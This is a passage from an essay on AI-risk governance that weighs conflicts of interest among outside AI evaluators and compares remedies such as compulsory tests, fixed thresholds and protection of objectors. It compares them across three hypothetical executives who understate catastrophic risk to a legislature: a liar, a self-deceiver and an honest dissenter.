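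Outside evaluators can have financial stakes too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. OpenAI's published rules for assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

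Non-profit evaluators have less to gain from pleasing a developer, but people who worry about catastrophe are presumably more likely to choose the job. Developers also choose their evaluators, and someone who sincerely thinks the risk is low will tend to see experts who agree with her as more competent.

An evaluator's report may also leave the company's own beliefs unchanged. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. The terms announced so far mostly cover what evaluators may see and publish, with much less on what a company must do when it disagrees with them.

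### The same remedy on three executives

The three executives who told a legislature that the risk was 2% would react differently to each of these measures.

| Remedy | Liar | Self-deceiver | Honest dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information | No effect, because he already knows | Moves her, but may wear off | Moves him if it bears on the point in dispute |
| Compulsory tests | Little effect unless others see the results | Removes her excuse | Costs him time, but may prove him right |
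| Thresholds fixed in advance | Binds him if outsiders can check the measurements | Binds her if she can't redefine the line | Binds him even when he is right |
| Listing weaknesses | He lists harmless ones | Worked well in one small experiment | Adds little if he has already considered them |
| Paying for accuracy | Reveals his real estimate, if the answer is confidential | Helps if effort can turn up clearer evidence | Rewards him if he is right |
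| Protecting objectors | Exposes him if a colleague knows the truth | Helps if a colleague still sees the danger | Helps him if he is the one objecting |
| Outside evaluators | Expose him if they can talk freely to staff | Provide a second judgement, but may not change hers | May overrule him wrongly |

Some of these measures work against each other. Publishing each executive's private estimate would catch the liar, but the self-deceiver would then have to defend her figure in public, and people who argue for a position tend to become surer of it. The honest dissenter might stop giving his real opinion if it could end up in a newspaper. Confidential questioning would get more honest answers from all three, but would leave the liar's testimony unchallenged.

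A company could publish only the average risk estimate of its senior staff, next to its leaders' public statements. A large gap would suggest, without naming anyone, that someone was choosing their words for the audience. If there were no gap, the leaders would probably be sincere, but they could still be wrong about the evidence.
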